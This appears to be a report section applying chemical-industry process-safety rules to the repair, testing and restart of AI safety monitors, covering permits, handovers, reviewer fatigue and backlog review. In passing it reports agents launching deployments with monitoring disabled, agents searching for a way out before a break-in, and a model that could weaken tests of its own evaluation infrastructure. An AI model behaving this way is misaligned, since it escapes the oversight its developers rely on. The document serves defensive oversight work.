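*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US chemical plants to issue a permit for welding and similar work near hazardous chemicals. The permit names the object to be worked on, gives the authorised dates and confirms that fire precautions are in place before the work starts. An AI developer could issue a similar permit for repairing a monitor, giving one engineer access to named components for a few hours. Unlike a paper permit, software can block any action the permit doesn't cover. A tool that enforced a list of permitted servers would probably have blocked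 the mistyped command that took down Amazon's storage service. Permits therefore also suit AI developers as a way to limit what a repair can affect, although they can't correct a wrong diagnosis.

Written procedures carry over less fully to AI systems, because these systems change constantly. Guidance attached to the chemical rule warns that checklists work well for stable processes but less well after extensive change. A developer can write down in advance who may stop the system, how to revoke an agent's access and where to find the records, but finding an unfamiliar fault will still depend on skill.

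Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on the AI's known weaknesses and on borderline cases, and they wanted their responsibilities clearly explained. The workshops didn't test accuracy, but an outage procedure could easily include a list of the agent's usual mistakes.

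### Handover and a second opinion

The other accident CSB describes happened at a detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore, where sludge had blocked the outlet of a reactor. The day-shift supervisor suggested a short burst of steam, and a more senior supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, agreed by phone. The day-shift supervisor left a one-line instruction to use steam to clear the blockage and spoke briefly to his successor. The night shift applied the steam continuously, and the reactor exploded within minutes, injuring four people.

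CSB recommends written instructions and an approval step for abnormal situations. It argues that a technical manager might have noticed the flaws in the Baltimore plan, and that both plants had time to investigate their problems more thoroughly. A second person had in fact approved the Baltimore plan, but he knew only what he had heard over the telephone, so his approval added little protection. Having one person diagnose a fault and another approve the restart helps only if the approver can examine the evidence independently.

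Before an AI monitor is restarted, the approver should see the test results and the list of changes, and preferably should not be responsible for the delayed work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing whether approval is meaningful by planting flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people and counting how many the reviewers reject. A developer could include an unsafe restart request in its outage drills. This test is only a proposal. There is also little direct evidence, beyond accidents like these, for separating the approver from the person responsible for the delayed work, but doing so takes little extra effort when the system is already stopped.

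Handover matters more in a long outage. When OpenAI's staff dealt with the compromised server in July 2026, the response leaders did not know about the agents' message board, which colleagues had seen in June. A useful handover would list what has failed and since when, what people have checked, which work is on hold and which temporary permissions are still open. CSB's digest on start-ups also recommends communication with feedback, a safeguard that applies to AI almost unchanged. If the night supervisor in Baltimore had repeated the plan in his own words, someone might have noticed the misunderstanding.

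### Too few reviewers

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week on its most-used internal platform, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Other models filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 of them a week. If the filtering failed and every flag went to a person, reviewers would have 2,000 times their normal load. At their usual pace, they would need nearly two years to read 5,000 flags from a single incident, though Anthropic could presumably speed up in an emergency.

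Applying other industries' safety rules to reviewers would make the shortage worse, because those rules limit how long people work. The US Code of Federal Regulations generally requires nuclear plant staff whose hours it restricts to have a 10-hour break between work periods and a 34-hour break in any nine days. The European Union lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

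Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations using AI agents rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 requests, so limiting how many decisions each reviewer makes might work better than limiting how many minutes they work.

Some skills are too rare for staff to work in rotation. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* describes a worker with unique skills who stays, under a formal waiver, past the legal limit of 16 hours in 24 to finish an important repair. An AI developer whose monitor only one engineer understands would face the same choice, and would do better to train a second engineer beforehand. Limits on working hours are worth copying, but only with a rule that slows the AI system to a pace the available people can handle.

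### Checks before restart

The US chemical rule requires two steps before a changed plant starts up. *Management of change* is a written procedure for deciding whether to make a change. It covers the technical reason for the change, its effects on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must approve it. A *pre-startup safety review* then confirms that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place and staff have finished their training.

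Two people died at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008 when a vessel exploded during a restart. Bayer had replaced the vessel and upgraded the control system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the company had not applied its standard pre-startup review to the new control system, had not tested and calibrated the equipment, and had not trained the operators adequately. The review should have caught the testing, calibration and training failures, though one accident can't show how much such reviews reduce risk.

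The chemical rule exempts a replacement that meets the original specification, and requires a pre-startup review of an existing plant only after a significant modification. These exemptions would be dangerous for AI. The hospital alert disappeared for more than three years after someone changed a drug's code in another system, which nobody would have called a significant modification of the alert. Restarting the same monitor with the same settings may need no discussion, but it should always need a test, because a test takes little effort.

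*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to test an AI system's scientific judgment that would also suit a repaired monitor. The method takes a verified reference and introduces one known change. Engineers could take a harmless session, change one command so that it deletes a customer's files, and check whether the monitor allows the original session and blocks the altered one. Because the sessions differ only in that command, judging both correctly shows that the monitor noticed the change.

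A handful of test cases is not enough to show that a monitor has been repaired properly. Suppose a monitor normally catches 95% of harmful actions, but a faulty repair has reduced this to 85%. With 20 harmful cases and a pass mark of 18, the faulty monitor would pass about 40% of the time. With 100 cases and a pass mark of 90, it would pass about 10% of the time, and a properly repaired monitor would fail only about 1% of the time.

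If the repair has left the monitor unable to detect one kind of harm, and only two of the 100 cases are of that kind, the monitor will usually still pass on its overall score. With ten cases of each kind, reviewers would find it hard to overlook that the monitor had missed all ten.

Engineers must also check that the agents' work reaches the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Engineers can detect this by sending a harmless test action through each route that agents use, since even a perfect score on the test cases would not reveal it.

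Developers already do some of this, as OpenAI did before it restored access to its long-running model. But OpenAI had closed only the holes it knew about when it restarted its cybersecurity tests before the Hugging Face break-in. It might have delayed that restart if reviewers had also asked why the agents had been looking for a way out.

The retest is most important when an AI model has helped with the repair, as Opus 4.6 did with the infrastructure for its own evaluations. Even engineers who don't understand every line the model wrote can compare the monitor's verdicts with known answers. The model should have no access to the test cases, the answers or the program that does the comparison, so that it can't make the test easier. Using a different model for the repair offers some protection, but less than it seems to if the two models share blind spots.

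### Reviewing what passed unchecked

Backlog review needs more attention in AI than the chemical rule gives it. Damage done while an AI monitor was off overnight may still be spreading in the morning, whereas a chemical plant that runs overnight without one of its safety valves and has no accident usually has nothing left to inspect.

The review should go back to the last time anyone knew the monitor worked, not just to the alarm. If the last successful test was a week before the repair, the example system has taken 700,000 actions since then. Its monitor can process 120,000 actions a day, but 100,000 new ones arrive daily, so clearing the backlog would take 35 days. With daily tests, it would take at most about five days.

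Keeping the system stopped a little longer helps a lot, because the repaired monitor can then spend all its time on old work. It could check the 98,500 unchecked actions from the bad day in about 20 hours. If a crude rule could narrow these down to 2% that included half of the harmful ones, the monitor could check that 2% in 24 minutes. It would raise about 13 alarms, nearly five of them real. People could examine these before the restart and still keep the delay under an hour, which few operators could reasonably object to.

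Reviewers could check the rest of the backlog after the restart, starting with the actions that will soon become impossible to undo. These times hold only if the system kept complete records and the rule for picking out risky actions works. A developer can check both in a drill.

### Recurring faults and near misses

US chemical plants must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. They must start the investigation within 48 hours, record what they do about the findings, and keep the report for five years. Because the rule covers near misses, plants can learn from far more incidents than if they investigated only disasters.

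An investigation achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 1996, two years before the fatal fire, Equilon's staff opened another partly filled drum, and a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended writing a procedure for such drums, but the company never finished it. The mechanics who kept resetting the AirAsia jet's rudder limiter also left a record each time, then closed the case.

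An AI developer could set a limit on temporary fixes. For example, if the same fault stopped a monitor three times in a month, the on-call engineer could no longer close the case by restarting the monitor. Someone with authority over the schedule would have to authorize a lasting repair or sign a statement accepting the risk. Rare faults that nobody understands would need a lower limit, because those were the ones Swedish operators tended to patch.

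The log should record each stage of a failure separately. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Hiring more reviewers could have shortened the delay by at most three minutes, so OpenAI would have gained more from finding out why it took so long to stop the run after the review began.

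Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report these times to governments, but governments may find it hard to compare companies that each choose their own measures. Logging inside a company should work better than it did in factories, because software can automatically record every missing verdict, even those from a ten-minute outage at night when nothing went wrong.
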